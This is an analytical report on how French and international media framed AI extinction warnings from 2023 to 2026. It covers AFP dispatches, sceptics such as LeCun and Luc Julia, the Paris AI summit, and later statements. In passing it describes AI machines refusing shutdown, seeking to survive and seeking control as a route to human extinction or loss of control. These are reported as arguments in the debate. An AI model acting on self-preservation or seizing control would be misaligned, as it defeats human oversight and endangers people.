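The Belgian public broadcaster RTBF published an article that is almost certainly AFP's French version, since it contains the same remark by Bengio in the same place. Its opening is more dismissive than the English one. It reports that experts and entrepreneurs say AI threatens humanity with "extinction", then asks whether this "still distant" disaster scenario is credible. The experts disagreed about whether it was distant, but the article treats this as settled.

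The following sentence says that countless science-fiction films inspired the nightmare. The English version says, more mildly, that philosophers and science-fiction writers often do the imagining because such machines do not yet exist. An English reader could therefore conclude that the evidence was thin, rather than that the fear came from the cinema. The French sentence also leaves out the machines' refusal to be switched off, the detail that best explains how people might lose control. Bengio's remark also changed slightly. In English, he says that "we are in trouble" once machines have a goal of self-preservation. In French, machines "seek to survive" and people "will have problems".

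If French outlets ran the same text, a researcher could find the science-fiction frame in several newspapers and mistake one AFP journalist's opening for a national attitude. The risk is greater when editors remove signs of a text's origin. *Contemplating the impact*, published by the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT World, is the same explainer under a new headline. The editors changed "told AFP" to "said" for both Dautenhahn and Bryson, so readers could not tell that the agency had interviewed only sceptics.

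Sorting articles by country would not help much. The Star's *AI poses ‘extinction’ risk, say experts* (2023) is Boyle's dispatch, printed in Malaysia the next day. It and the versions in Egypt, Belgium, Turkey and the Philippines would count as five articles from five countries, although all of them probably came from AFP.

Sorting articles by language can also count foreign coverage as French. News 24 has a French web address and published its long article on existential risk in French, but everyone it quotes works in North America. The text appears to be a machine translation of an article in MIT Technology Review. It calls Hendrycks the director of the "PCSRA", the French initials of a Canadian farm-income support scheme whose English initials, CAIS, are also those of the Center for AI Safety. The article also quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, comparing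 warnings of extinction to contagious ghost stories, a remark that a careless count would record as French scepticism.

Two video publishers with French roots are also hard to classify. On 30 May the American page of Brut, a French company that makes short videos for social media, carried *AI could lead to extinction?* (2023), with a one-line summary saying that experts had warned of the possibility. Two weeks later Euronews, a European channel founded in Lyon, published *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (2023). Its headline attributed the belief to an "activist group", while the summary called the video the latest in a series of alarms by experts. A viewer who trusts experts but discounts activists could draw opposite conclusions about the same warning from the two labels.

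## Which experts did French journalists turn to?

French journalists could turn to well-known French sceptics such as Yann LeCun, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and the engineer Luc Julia. Ganascia and Julia had written books against inflated ideas of AI years before the pause letter. The two scientists most closely associated with the warnings, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, live in Canada, and only Bengio gives interviews in French. The dated interviews and broadcasts are too few to establish that French media relied on sceptics, though it would not be surprising if they had. Laurence Devillers, whom a reader could easily take for another sceptic, signed the pause letter.

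### Yann LeCun

LeCun was well known in France before anyone asked him about extinction. Since the 1980s he has worked on artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples in a way loosely inspired by the brain. Many people mocked the approach for decades before it became the basis of generative AI, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. In 2016 the Collège de France, a prestigious public institution, made him a visiting professor. *Le « Deep learning », une révolution en Intelligence artificielle* (2016), the press release for his lectures there, introduced him as the director of Facebook's AI laboratory, so the French public came to know him as both a scholar and a company executive.

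Le Monde interviewed Yann LeCun on 28 April 2023, when he compared a slowdown to a new obscurantism. In mid-June, Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that he had called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". These short quotations leave out his reasons, which he gave at length in a 2024 interview in English, available as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

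LeCun thinks an intelligent agent needs to understand the physical world, remember things for a long time, reason and plan. He argues that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can do these things only in a primitive way, if at all. They learn from text, which contains little of what people know about the world. He estimates that a large training set holds about 2 × 10^13 bytes (10^13 tokens, or pieces of words, at two bytes each). A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10^15 bytes, roughly fifty times as much.

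LeCun also thinks that a language model's errors accumulate as it writes, one token at a time. If each token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of staying on course. On this view, a program that goes off course so quickly, and has no model of the world in which to test its plans, could not outwit humanity. LeCun expects researchers to build better systems eventually, but he thinks engineers will give them objectives and guardrails. He says the urge to dominate evolved in social species and will not appear in a machine by itself.

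The calculation holds only if errors are independent and permanent. But a model can notice a mistake and go back, and developers have since trained models to do so. They have also built agents on language models that complete long programming tasks, so the claim about planning is much less convincing now. The comparison with a child is a better argument, but a program could do great damage through computer networks without knowing how a cup falls. And the argument that AI could cause extinction is based on badly chosen aims, not on an urge to dominate.

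LeCun's position also suited his employer, Meta. The company let outsiders download its Llama models, and strict rules on releasing models would have hurt that strategy. In the podcast, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else.

By May 2026, Yann LeCun had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. That month, Fortune (2026) reported his advice not to listen to chief executives, who he thinks stand to gain from making their products seem powerful. He was speaking mainly about predictions of mass unemployment, but he added that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. LeCun now stands to gain from his own position too, since investors have more reason to back AMI Labs if they believe language models are a dead end.

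### Jean-Gabriel Ganascia

Ganascia is a computer scientist at Sorbonne University and a former chair of the ethics committee of the CNRS, the national research organisation. His book *Le Mythe de la Singularité* appeared in 2017. The Singularity is a hypothetical moment after which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow or control them.

Believers in the Singularity often extrapolate from Moore's law, which holds that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Ganascia replies that this is only an observed pattern, which may not continue, and that more computing power does not amount to more intelligence. He also distinguishes a machine's ability to act without an operator from the autonomy of a person, who can choose their own ends.

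He then asks why people believe the story anyway. He compares it with Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious doctrines that saw the material world as a botched creation the spirit must escape. In his view, technology companies behave like firefighters who start fires, because they announce a catastrophe and then offer to protect everyone from it.

Ganascia's argument works better against the futurists of the 2000s than against the signatories of 2023. The signatories did not rely on Moore's law, and a machine that never chooses its own goals could still pursue a bad goal chosen by its makers. A prediction can also be true even if it resembles a religious story. Ganascia is more persuasive when he insists that a conceivable scenario isn't necessarily probable, since neither of the two warnings included probabilities.

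Reporters had an obvious reason to call him in 2023, since he was a computer scientist whose book had already made the case against warnings of human extinction from AI. It is unclear how many did.

### Antonio Casilli in Libération

On 20 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, Libération published a special issue on AI that included an interview with Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies the human labour behind digital services. The headline was a question about whether "AI anxiety" would follow eco-anxiety. In *What is 'AI Anxiety'?*, his own summary of the interview, Casilli (2023) said that the panic was not spontaneous and that the producers of AI often spread the alarming stories themselves, to make people believe in an almost magical technology beyond human control.

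This clearly uses the marketing frame in a national daily, though the opinion is the guest's. Casilli knows the industry well, so he is a good person to ask why companies talk as they do, but his research gives him less authority on whether a future system could resist its operators. The headline is harder to classify because comparing fear of AI with eco-anxiety makes it a psychological complaint, but people with eco-anxiety are worried about something real.

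### Laurence Devillers

Devillers, a professor of AI at the public Sorbonne University, studies speech, emotion and conversation between people and machines. She has often criticised companies' claims about their chatbots. She had already signed the pause letter when she complained on France Inter in 2023 about ChatGPT's sources, though the complaint could make her sound like an opponent of the letter.

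Her most recent appearance makes the label "sceptic" fit even less well. On 4 December 2026, Public Sénat, the Senate's television channel, presented an episode of its programme *Longue Vue* with her as the guest. Jourdin (2026) used her warning as the headline, *Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs* ("Without safeguards, we are heading for major risks"). He introduced the programme by asking whether AI could escape its creators, whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and who would hold power in a world dominated by AI.

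"Major risks" does not necessarily include extinction, and the questions came from the programme. But a researcher would classify Devillers as a sceptic based on her remarks about ChatGPT and as an alarmed expert based on her signature or this headline. The two positions are compatible, since someone can think that chatbots are unreliable and also that careless companies could lose control of later systems.

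### Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

Bengio has been available to the French press since the day the pause letter became public, when Mila invited journalists to question him. His reasons at the time were more moderate than his later reputation suggests. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that the speed of progress had changed his mind. He stressed that the signatories did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous. He thought the likely danger in the coming years was what people with bad intentions, or unaware of the consequences, might do with such tools.

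Bengio also distanced himself from "long-termism", the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He wrote that harm to people alive today was much more tangible. He answered the question of whether the fears were science fiction by pointing to discrimination and armed drones. He mentioned systems that might become harmful despite their programmers' objectives, but called such long-term risks harder to predict.

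Two months later he signed the extinction statement. A French reporter who interviewed him in early April could accurately have described him as worried about disinformation and democracy, with views close to those of Devillers. By June, the reporter would have needed to ask him about extinction to describe his views accurately.

Hinton became a leading voice in May 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the risks. He is one of the founders of modern neural network research and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. His main argument is that digital minds could come to know far more than any human because they can share knowledge much faster. Thousands of copies of one program can each learn something different and then combine what they have learned almost at once, while people can pass on knowledge only slowly, through speech or writing. He also expects digital minds to seek control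 as a means to their other goals.

He also talks about other risks. In evidence to a Canadian Senate committee, he listed echo chambers, mass surveillance, phishing, new viruses and weapons that decide whom to kill, and said all these short-term risks needed urgent attention. This partly answers the distraction argument, at least in his own case.

Hinton speaks to the press in English, so French audiences rely on translation, subtitles or dubbing. More people also handle a translated quotation before it is published, and the French text on the extinction statement credited him with a phrase from a letter he had never signed. LeCun and Bengio speak French, so they can correct a French interviewer on the spot.

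### Campaigners, politicians and Laurent Alexandre

Two French organisations now argue publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Pause IA belongs to an international campaign for a halt in development, and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, or CeSIA, works on research, training and policy. Neither existed when the pause letter was published in March 2023, so a journalist who wanted a French defender of it had to find an individual signatory, such as Raja Chatila or Vincent Corruble. The newer groups are easier to find, but editors can introduce their members as activists, as Euronews did with another group in June 2023. They are more likely to introduce LeCun as a scientist, despite his commercial interests.

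Laurent Alexandre trained as a surgeon and is not an AI researcher. He founded the health website Doctissimo and has written popular books about AI since at least 2017. In late 2025 the activist site Contre Attaque, which is very hostile to him, described him touring the studios to promote a book, *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"). It quoted him as saying on the radio station RMC that most degree courses were useless. His alarm in this case was about education and work, and counting him as an expert who warned of extinction would require an interview in which he did so.

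Politicians also used the vocabulary of the warnings. In October 2026, guests on *Ici l'Europe*, a European affairs programme broadcast by France 24, the parliamentary channel LCP and Public Sénat, debated whether Europe had been right to regulate AI. Poussart (2026) quoted one of them, the Green member of the European Parliament David Cormand, in the headline *il y a un risque existentiel pour notre civilisation et notre démocratie* ("there is an existential risk for our civilisation and our democracy"). A democracy can collapse without humanity dying out, so a search for "existential risk" would find this programme whether or not anyone on it discussed extinction.

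### The dispute over Luc Julia

Julia was a regular critic of AI hype well before ChatGPT. In January 2019, *L’intelligence artificielle n’existe pas et la voiture autonome n’existera jamais* (Colombain, 2019), on franceinfo, introduced him as one of the inventors of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, who was contradicting the prevailing marketing talk about AI. Julia was then vice-president for innovation at Samsung and head of its AI laboratory, so he too worked for a company with products to sell. The trade publication ActuIA described his new book as an attempt to separate "Hollywood" AI from the real kind, which he would rather call augmented intelligence. Four years before the pause letter, he was already giving journalists most of the material they needed for both the marketing frame and the science-fiction frame.

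On 18 June 2025 he testified to the Senate's economic affairs committee. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), the notice sent to members a week earlier, listed him as the only witness that morning and announced a live broadcast of the hearing. It described him as the designer of Siri, an AI specialist and Renault's scientific director.

Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher who makes popular videos as "Monsieur Phi", published a long criticism of the testimony later that year. He accused Julia of giving the senators false and outdated information about language models. The dispute that followed was about both Julia's credentials and his testimony.

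The Senate overstated Julia's credentials by calling him Siri's "designer" without qualification, which suggests that he made it. Adam Cheyer, Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber founded the company that launched Siri, and Apple bought it in 2010. Julia had worked with Cheyer on earlier assistants at SRI International, a Californian research institute, and later directed Siri at Apple. He can reasonably claim a share in its history, and Colombain's "one of the inventors" at least acknowledged that there were others.

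Luc Julia's post at Renault is also a little uncertain. Thinkers50, which promotes management thinkers, lists him as the carmaker's chief scientific officer since 2021, but a speaker biography, Infoshare's *Luc Julia*, puts the job in the past tense. In any case, the early Siri did not run on a large language model, so even inventing all of it would not guarantee up-to-date knowledge of ChatGPT.

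Giraud is not an engineer either, but he has studied the subject closely. His 480-page book on the philosophy of large language models, published in 2025, opens with the claim that humans have lost their monopoly on language. Anselin (2026) called it stimulating and ambitious in *Robots parleurs*, published in the online review La Vie des idées. By his account, language models seem to build an internal representation of what they are talking about rather than repeat fragments of text at random.

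Giraud's lack of an engineering career hardly matters when he says a fact is wrong, because anyone can check it. His credentials matter more when he discusses whether a model really represents the world, but specialists disagree about that too.

A search of the archives for the second half of 2025 would be needed to establish which newspapers took up the criticism, whether they checked it themselves, and how Julia answered each charge. Journalists continued to interview him. On 26 February 2026 the stock market site Boursorama carried an interview from the financial publisher Zonebourse, *Pour Luc Julia, "l'intelligence artificielle n'existe toujours pas"*. It says only that he is "often presented" as one of Siri's fathers, and it does not mention Giraud.

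Julia had not changed his position. He called the hype around AI a "permanent lie" and the idea of an AI that surpasses people in every field "completely ridiculous". He compared each system to a hammer or a screwdriver, good at one kind of job. He recommended smaller, more specialised models because general ones are trained on the whole internet, which is full of unreliable material. He also pointed out that companies like OpenAI were losing enormous sums and selling their services below cost.

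The financial argument is the strongest of these, but a company can lose money on a very capable machine. The comparison with a hammer was already out of date, because the same general models could translate, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. Unreliable data do not prove his point either, since people also learn from unreliable sources, and developers filter the data and train models further on answers they can check.

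In April 2026 Alexandre told National Assembly deputies to "stop the denial" about AI and criticised Julia as too reassuring, according to the unsigned site Mind Map IA, which summarised a clip from the hearing. According to the same summary, Alexandre argued that AI already surpassed experts at several tasks, especially programming. Like Giraud's criticism, this was about what AI could already do. If Julia underestimates present models, his reassurance about future ones is less credible, but it does not follow that those models will escape control.

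### False balance and its opposite

False balance occurs when a journalist gives two positions equal weight although the evidence, or the great majority of experts, supports one of them. The classic example is coverage of climate change. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that just over half of a sample of articles from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural explanations of global warming. Readers could easily have thought that climate scientists were evenly split.

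AFP twice came close to reporting a real disagreement as if one side had already won. Its French dispatch on the extinction statement apparently quoted no critics, but for its explainer four weeks later, the agency interviewed only sceptics.

Detecting either fault requires some idea of what experts think. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI researchers are not necessarily good at forecasting, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but the field was clearly divided. Quoting one worried researcher and one sceptic is therefore not false balance of the kind found in the climate articles, while quoting only LeCun or only Hinton leaves out a large group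 of specialists.

The debate that Grallet and Pons published in May 2023 had one speaker on each side, but the comparison was not necessarily fair, because Yuval Noah Harari is a historian and LeCun is an AI researcher. Readers might well have concluded that people who understood the technology were less worried than those who did not. A debate between LeCun and Bengio would have given a different impression. Several other people who voiced alarm in French media, including Alexandre and Cormand, also came from outside the field, as did some sceptics, such as Casilli and the columnist Gaspard Koenig.

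Those who say that French media relied on sceptics can point to LeCun in Le Monde, Casilli in Libération, the AFP explainer and Julia's long career as a guest. The counterexamples are Devillers's signature and her recent broadcast, Cormand's headline and the many reports that quoted Hinton or Bengio. Other commentators, such as Arthur Mensch, the head of the AI company Mistral, and the essayist Fabrice Epelboin, would also need classifying. Anyone can lengthen either list by searching for names that fit it, and the most quotable guests are the easiest to remember.

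The claim of reliance is therefore plausible but unproven. Counting an expert's appearances would not be enough to test it. If Julia gave a hundred interviews about AI and extinction came up in five, only those five would be relevant. To test the claim fairly, a researcher would collect every item from a given period that mentioned extinction or loss of control, whoever the guest was. The researcher would then record what each person said about that danger, and whether the newspaper's own journalist or a news agency chose to quote them.

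## Did coverage change around the Paris summit of February 2025?

France hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The first summit in the series was held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government wanted to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems. The French hosts were more interested in investment, and French media seem largely to have followed them. But French coverage had dealt with money and sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to manage without American and Chinese suppliers, well before the Paris summit. Nobody seems to have counted how much space Le Monde, Libération and Le Figaro gave to extinction before, during and after the summit, so the evidence for a shift consists of a radio schedule, a few articles and some word counts.

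### From Bletchley Park to Hinton's Nobel Prize

The British organisers capped their summit at 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The governments there, including France's, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed to support a scientific report on the risks, with Yoshua Bengio as its chair. Since the danger of losing control was on the official agenda, even a sceptical French correspondent would have had to mention it.

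Four months later, in March 2024, the French government's AI commission gave editors a very different story. Its report recommended spending about €5 billion a year for five years so that France could catch up. The commission's fifteen members included Yann LeCun, Luc Julia, Cédric O and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. None was well known for warning of extinction, so critics who took that danger seriously had reason to call the membership one-sided. But journalists who covered the report as an economic plan described it accurately.

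By that summer, foreign policy specialists were also studying how people talked about the dangers. In *Les risques de l'IA*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), Pajot (2024) treated AI as a strategic technology and the discourse about its risks as an issue between states.

Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 was the best opportunity of the period to get the warnings into the news. Every general newspaper reports the Nobel Prizes. Hinton had left Google, so he had no product to sell, and he told reporters on the day of the announcement that he worried about AI systems getting out of control. An editor could put this in the headline, leave it for the last paragraph or cut it. The three dailies' Nobel articles would therefore be a better guide to editors' interest in the danger than their articles about Bletchley, where the organisers had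 chosen the subject.

### What competed for space in February 2025

Bengio and his colleagues published the full International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. There was a lot of other AI news at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled American ones at much lower cost, and Donald Trump had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States.

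Agence France-Presse previewed the summit on 4 February. The version that Fortune published, *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025), has a headline describing the meeting as a "wake-up call" for Europe, which suggests that the danger is Europe falling behind. A photo caption lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mensch among the guests and describes Hassabis as a Nobel Prize winner. Altman and Hassabis had both signed the extinction statement, but a reader of the headline and caption would take them for guests at a trade event.

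On the eve of the summit, Emmanuel Macron announced on France 2 that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France, and he compared the sum with Stargate. The French technology newsletter Cafétech thought people would remember nothing else. Its article *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* ("Billions for AI... and nothing else") compared the summit to Choose France, the annual event at which Macron courts foreign companies, and said that debates about safety no longer attracted much interest. Cafétech blamed Trump, who in January had repealed an order requiring safety tests for the most powerful models, and governments that were afraid of missing the promised revolution.

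An editor could prefer the €109 billion story without thinking the extinction warnings foolish. It had a single figure and an obvious French angle, and the president had announced the sum on television. Bengio's report was long and full of qualifications, and much of it summarised research that specialists already knew.

The organisers had also given the report little prominence. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says discussion of it was relegated to a back room, while participating organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats in hotels around Paris. It concludes that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". That overstates the case a little, since the final declaration still called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". But the low profile given to risk does help explain the coverage,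 because a reporter who spent two days in the main hall would have heard much more about investment than about loss of control, and would have had to seek out people who could explain the danger.

On the second day of the summit, Vice-President J. D. Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. The British government complained that the text did not deal sufficiently with national security, while Vance warned against too much regulation. SiliconANGLE's *Paris AI Summit* (2025) put both refusals in one headline, with the words "safe" and "inclusive" in quotation marks, and a reader could easily conclude that the two governments had rejected safety together. A French newspaper that led with the refusals would have been covering a dispute between allies, and could have done so without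 mentioning extinction.

American journalists noticed the change of tone as it happened. Axios headlined its article *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Bengio complained on social media that leaders needed to take AI's major risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for more focus and urgency. Although such warnings had been the official subject at Bletchley, Axios printed both complaints under the label "the other side", after citing a participant who was confident that the right conversations were taking place.

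### France Inter's special day

France Inter devoted most of its talk programmes on 10 February to AI. Radio France published the schedule in *IA : il faut qu'on s'parle !* (2025) ("AI: we need to talk!"), which is the fullest evidence of how a large French broadcaster planned to cover AI during the summit. The announcement begins with promises and challenges "from medicine to ecology", followed by Europe's wish to become a responsible technological leader as American and Chinese companies grow stronger.

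The morning began with the philosopher Frédéric Worms, followed by a report on robots in Chinese care homes and an item on music generated by AI. Patrice Caine, the head of the defence group Thales, was the guest at 7.50. The main interview, at 8.20, was with Mensch and the telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel, who has invested in both Mistral and Le Monde. Later programmes covered medicine, with five guests, and the environmental impact of AI, with three. In the evening, Fabienne Sintes presented her programme live from the Grand Palais. It included a long interview with Amodei and a report on the low-paid workers in Kenya on whom AI companies rely. Listeners could then phone in to ask how AI would affect their future.

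No item has a title about extinction, loss of control or safety. Of the sixteen outside guests, five founded or ran technology companies, and none was an independent researcher known for warning of extinction. Bengio, who had just published the main scientific report on the risks, would have been an obvious guest.

The schedule shows which subjects the producers thought deserved a programme of their own. Present harms did quite well by this measure, with an hour on the environment and a report from Kenya. Extinction had no programme of its own, though it may have come up on air, which the schedule does not record. Amodei had signed the extinction statement and talks about catastrophic risks in many interviews, so Sintes may well have asked him about them. A listener could also have raised extinction during the phone-in.

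### INA's word counts

The national audiovisual institute, INA, archives French television and radio and uses software to transcribe the broadcasts. In its first annual news barometer, INA (2025) reported that people on sixteen channels and stations said "IA" or "intelligence artificielle" seven times as often after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 as before. It compared two periods of equal length, which together ran from 30 October 2020 to 31 December 2024. The data covered the evening news on five general channels, four news channels from 6 a.m. to midnight, and seven radio stations from 6 to 10 a.m.

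The comparison ends six weeks before the Paris summit, so it cannot show whether people talked about AI more in February 2025. The next edition, INA (2026), does not fill the gap because its long-term subjects are drug trafficking, the birth rate and mental health. AI was not among the hundred most spoken words of 2024 or 2025, so even after a sevenfold increase and the summit, it remained a modest subject beside wars, budgets and changes of prime minister. Elon Musk became one of the twenty most mentioned people of 2025, which INA attributes to his role in American politics.

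A monthly figure should be easy to obtain. An INA data journalist told Mediaconnect that anyone can search for a word or name on the institute's public site, which then covered January 2015 to November 2025. The journalist also warned that even the best AI tools make mistakes, and INA advises readers to treat its numbers as indications of a trend.

The volume of coverage doesn't show how extinction was framed, or even whether the people who mentioned it feared it or laughed at it. Suppose that before ChatGPT, a channel mentioned AI 100 times a year and 10 of those mentions concerned human extinction. If it later mentioned AI 700 times a year and extinction 20 times, its viewers heard about extinction twice as often, but extinction's share of the AI coverage fell from 10 percent to about 3. A critic could truthfully say either that the channel had paid more attention to the danger or that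 it had marginalised it.

General words for danger are no better evidence of a change in AI coverage. Between 2024 and 2025, "risk" rose from 53rd to 46th in INA's ranking, "fear" rose from 85th to 75th, and "threat" entered the list. AI probably had little to do with these increases, given the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and a strike on Iran.

The barometer's results also depend on which hours of radio it covers. On France Inter's special day, those hours would have included Worms, Caine, Mensch and Niel, but not the programme on the environment, the phone-in or the interview with Amodei, the guest most likely to mention a catastrophe.

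INA has used a method that would work better. For its study of drug trafficking, it looked for places that people mentioned in the same turn of speech as the drug trade. It could search the same way for turns containing both "IA" and "extinction", month by month from 2023. Someone would still have to read the transcripts to separate the warnings from the jokes, but there would be far fewer to read.

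### The counter-summit

On the afternoon of 10 February, critics of AI held a counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde, a short walk from the Grand Palais. The philosopher Éric Sadin devised it and organised it with the SNJ, the national journalists' union. Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices, a group of artists' and authors' unions, welcomed it in *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025) as a chance to describe the concrete effects of AI on people's lives and work. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025), a notice published in January, announced about twenty speakers, including teachers, journalists, translators, dubbing artists, actors and makers of animated films. Anne Hidalgo, the mayor of Paris, was due to attend.

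Another group of opponents, a coalition of French civil society organisations called Hiatus, had formed three days earlier. In its founding text, *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (2025), the coalition accused the government of subordinating public policy to the interests of technology companies. It also objected to AI's harm to people and the environment, and to the idea that AI's spread was inevitable.

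A French journalist looking for critics that week could therefore find many without meeting anyone who feared extinction. The dubbing artist could describe work already lost, in French and in a theatre near the press room, while people worried about loss of control were giving talks in hotels about what future systems might do. If articles about the summit quoted the artists and left out the safety researchers, that may be because editors found the artists easier to reach and understand.

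The SNJ, which took part in the event, represents many of the journalists who covered the summit. Those who saw AI as a threat to their own jobs had a personal reason to find that threat more urgent than a scenario about superintelligence, though this does not show that their articles were biased.

Sadin's own fears are harder to classify than the programme suggests. In an article published in English by Green Left, he wrote that "omniscient systems" increasingly administer the course of events and take over the faculties that make people human. He asked what role would be left for humanity on Earth. This comes close to describing an existential risk without extinction, so a search for "extinction" would miss it. In his account, though, people gradually hand over control because the machines are convenient, and no machine needs to resist its operators.

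In the online review AOC, the sociologist Dominique Boullier (2025) used the moment to urge Europe to "secede" from the American model and defend a civilisation of law and democratic debate. He thought the fear of falling behind worked like a tyranny that pushed everyone to copy OpenAI, even though large language models were only a passing stage in the history of AI. Unlike Macron, who wanted Europe to win the AI race, Boullier wanted it to withdraw, but both were mainly concerned with Europe's place in the world.

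Nouvel Hay noted that the French and foreign press regularly published Sadin's op-eds. By February 2025, CeSIA and Pause IA could have supplied op-eds about extinction too, so comparing how many of each the three dailies printed that month would give some evidence of their editors' preferences.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. As with Musk in 2023, French editors could lead with the scientists or the celebrities.

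This statement is a better test than the summit of whether editors had lost interest in the danger. In February, the French government set the agenda, and a newspaper that wrote mainly about investment was reporting what happened. In October, extinction and loss of control were among the signatories' main reasons, and no French announcement competed with them for space. If the dailies gave the statement as much room as they had given the letters of 2023, the summit largely explains the shift in February. If they ran only a few lines of wire copy, that would suggest the editors themselves had lost interest.

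Libération (2025) had printed a two-page interview with Sadin four days earlier, in its weekend edition of 18 and 19 October. The newspaper introduced him as a prophet of doom to some and an exceptionally clear-sighted whistle-blower to others. Sadin, who had a new book, *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* ("The Desert of Ourselves"), saw generative AI as a very worrying turning point in the human condition. He told Libération that chatbots produce a "language of death" that will surround people and make their thinking more uniform. He also expected the machines to study how people express themselves and choose the words most likely to move them, mainly to sell them things.

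Libération still gave a lot of space to a very dark view of AI, but one in which humanity survives and people remain consumers. Its June 2023 interview with Antonio Casilli had also concerned what companies do to people, and in that respect the Paris summit does not seem to have changed much. Two interviews more than two years apart do not establish a policy, but they fit the newspaper's long-standing interest in work and social conflict.

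### New Delhi and Arthur Mensch

The next summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Official delegations came from more than 80 countries, according to CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). The final declaration had seven "chakras", or pillars, with titles such as "democratising AI resources". As its headline shows, CeSIA was disappointed by the lack of constraints.

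Altman and Amodei, who both head American companies, had nevertheless put the dangers back in the news. At the summit, Altman suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because he thought true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. In January, Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the risks of advanced systems, including their possible use to make biological weapons.

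On 20 February, Le Monde and France Inter interviewed Mensch in New Delhi. Le Monde's article opens with a question about the Americans' warnings. "These are mostly distraction tactics," he replied. He thought the real risk in the near future was that AI would have a massive influence on how people think and vote, and said the people who talked about extreme risks owned the tools capable of this. He called those risks "still science fiction" and the speeches about them deliberate diversions.

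Mensch combined the marketing frame, the science-fiction frame and the distraction argument in a few sentences. His worry about elections is serious whatever happens with superintelligence. His claim about motives fits Altman and Amodei, who control widely used assistants, but not Bengio or Hinton, who give similar warnings and sell no chatbot. Mensch also has an interest of his own, because Mistral sells itself as the European alternative and benefits when people distrust American assistants. Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026) reports that he used his speech at the summit to oppose the concentration of AI in a few corporations and to urge countries to own and control their systems.

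Mensch had held much the same view before the Paris summit. On 4 February 2025, Hogg (2025) reported in Fortune that he had described the American executives' obsession with machines outsmarting people as a "very religious" fascination. The New Delhi interview is therefore poor evidence that French opinion had turned against the warnings in the meantime. If anything had changed, it was the size of Mensch's audience. Mistral had become the best-known French AI company, and France Inter had already given him its main morning interview on the first day of the Paris summit.

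The interview is also evidence that extinction had not disappeared from French coverage. A year after the summit, Le Monde still asked a French executive about the warnings and put his answer in a headline. The newspaper attributed the phrase "distraction tactics" to Mensch and set out the Americans' concerns before his reply, so it reported the accusation without endorsing it.

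## How did French media report the warnings of September 2026?

In September 2026, a researcher left the American AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Four days later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed slower development. News agencies and French news sites mostly reported this as serious news. Magazines and opinion sites were more divided. Some explained the danger, a philosopher at the Catholic website Aleteia drew a lesson from it about childlessness, and Atlantico and Blast published articles about who stood to gain from the alarm.

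Most of these articles come from agencies and online outlets. Le Figaro and France Inter appear only where other writers cite them. Assessing coverage by Le Monde, Libération, franceinfo and BFMTV would require searching their archives for September 2026.

### The week of 8 September

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry, and accused both companies of racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his next sentence, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives and senior researchers, if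 anything, toned down their fears for the press and were franker in private.

The next day he responded more concretely to the suspicion that the warnings were marketing. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a rise in the company's value. By then his post had more than 115 million views.

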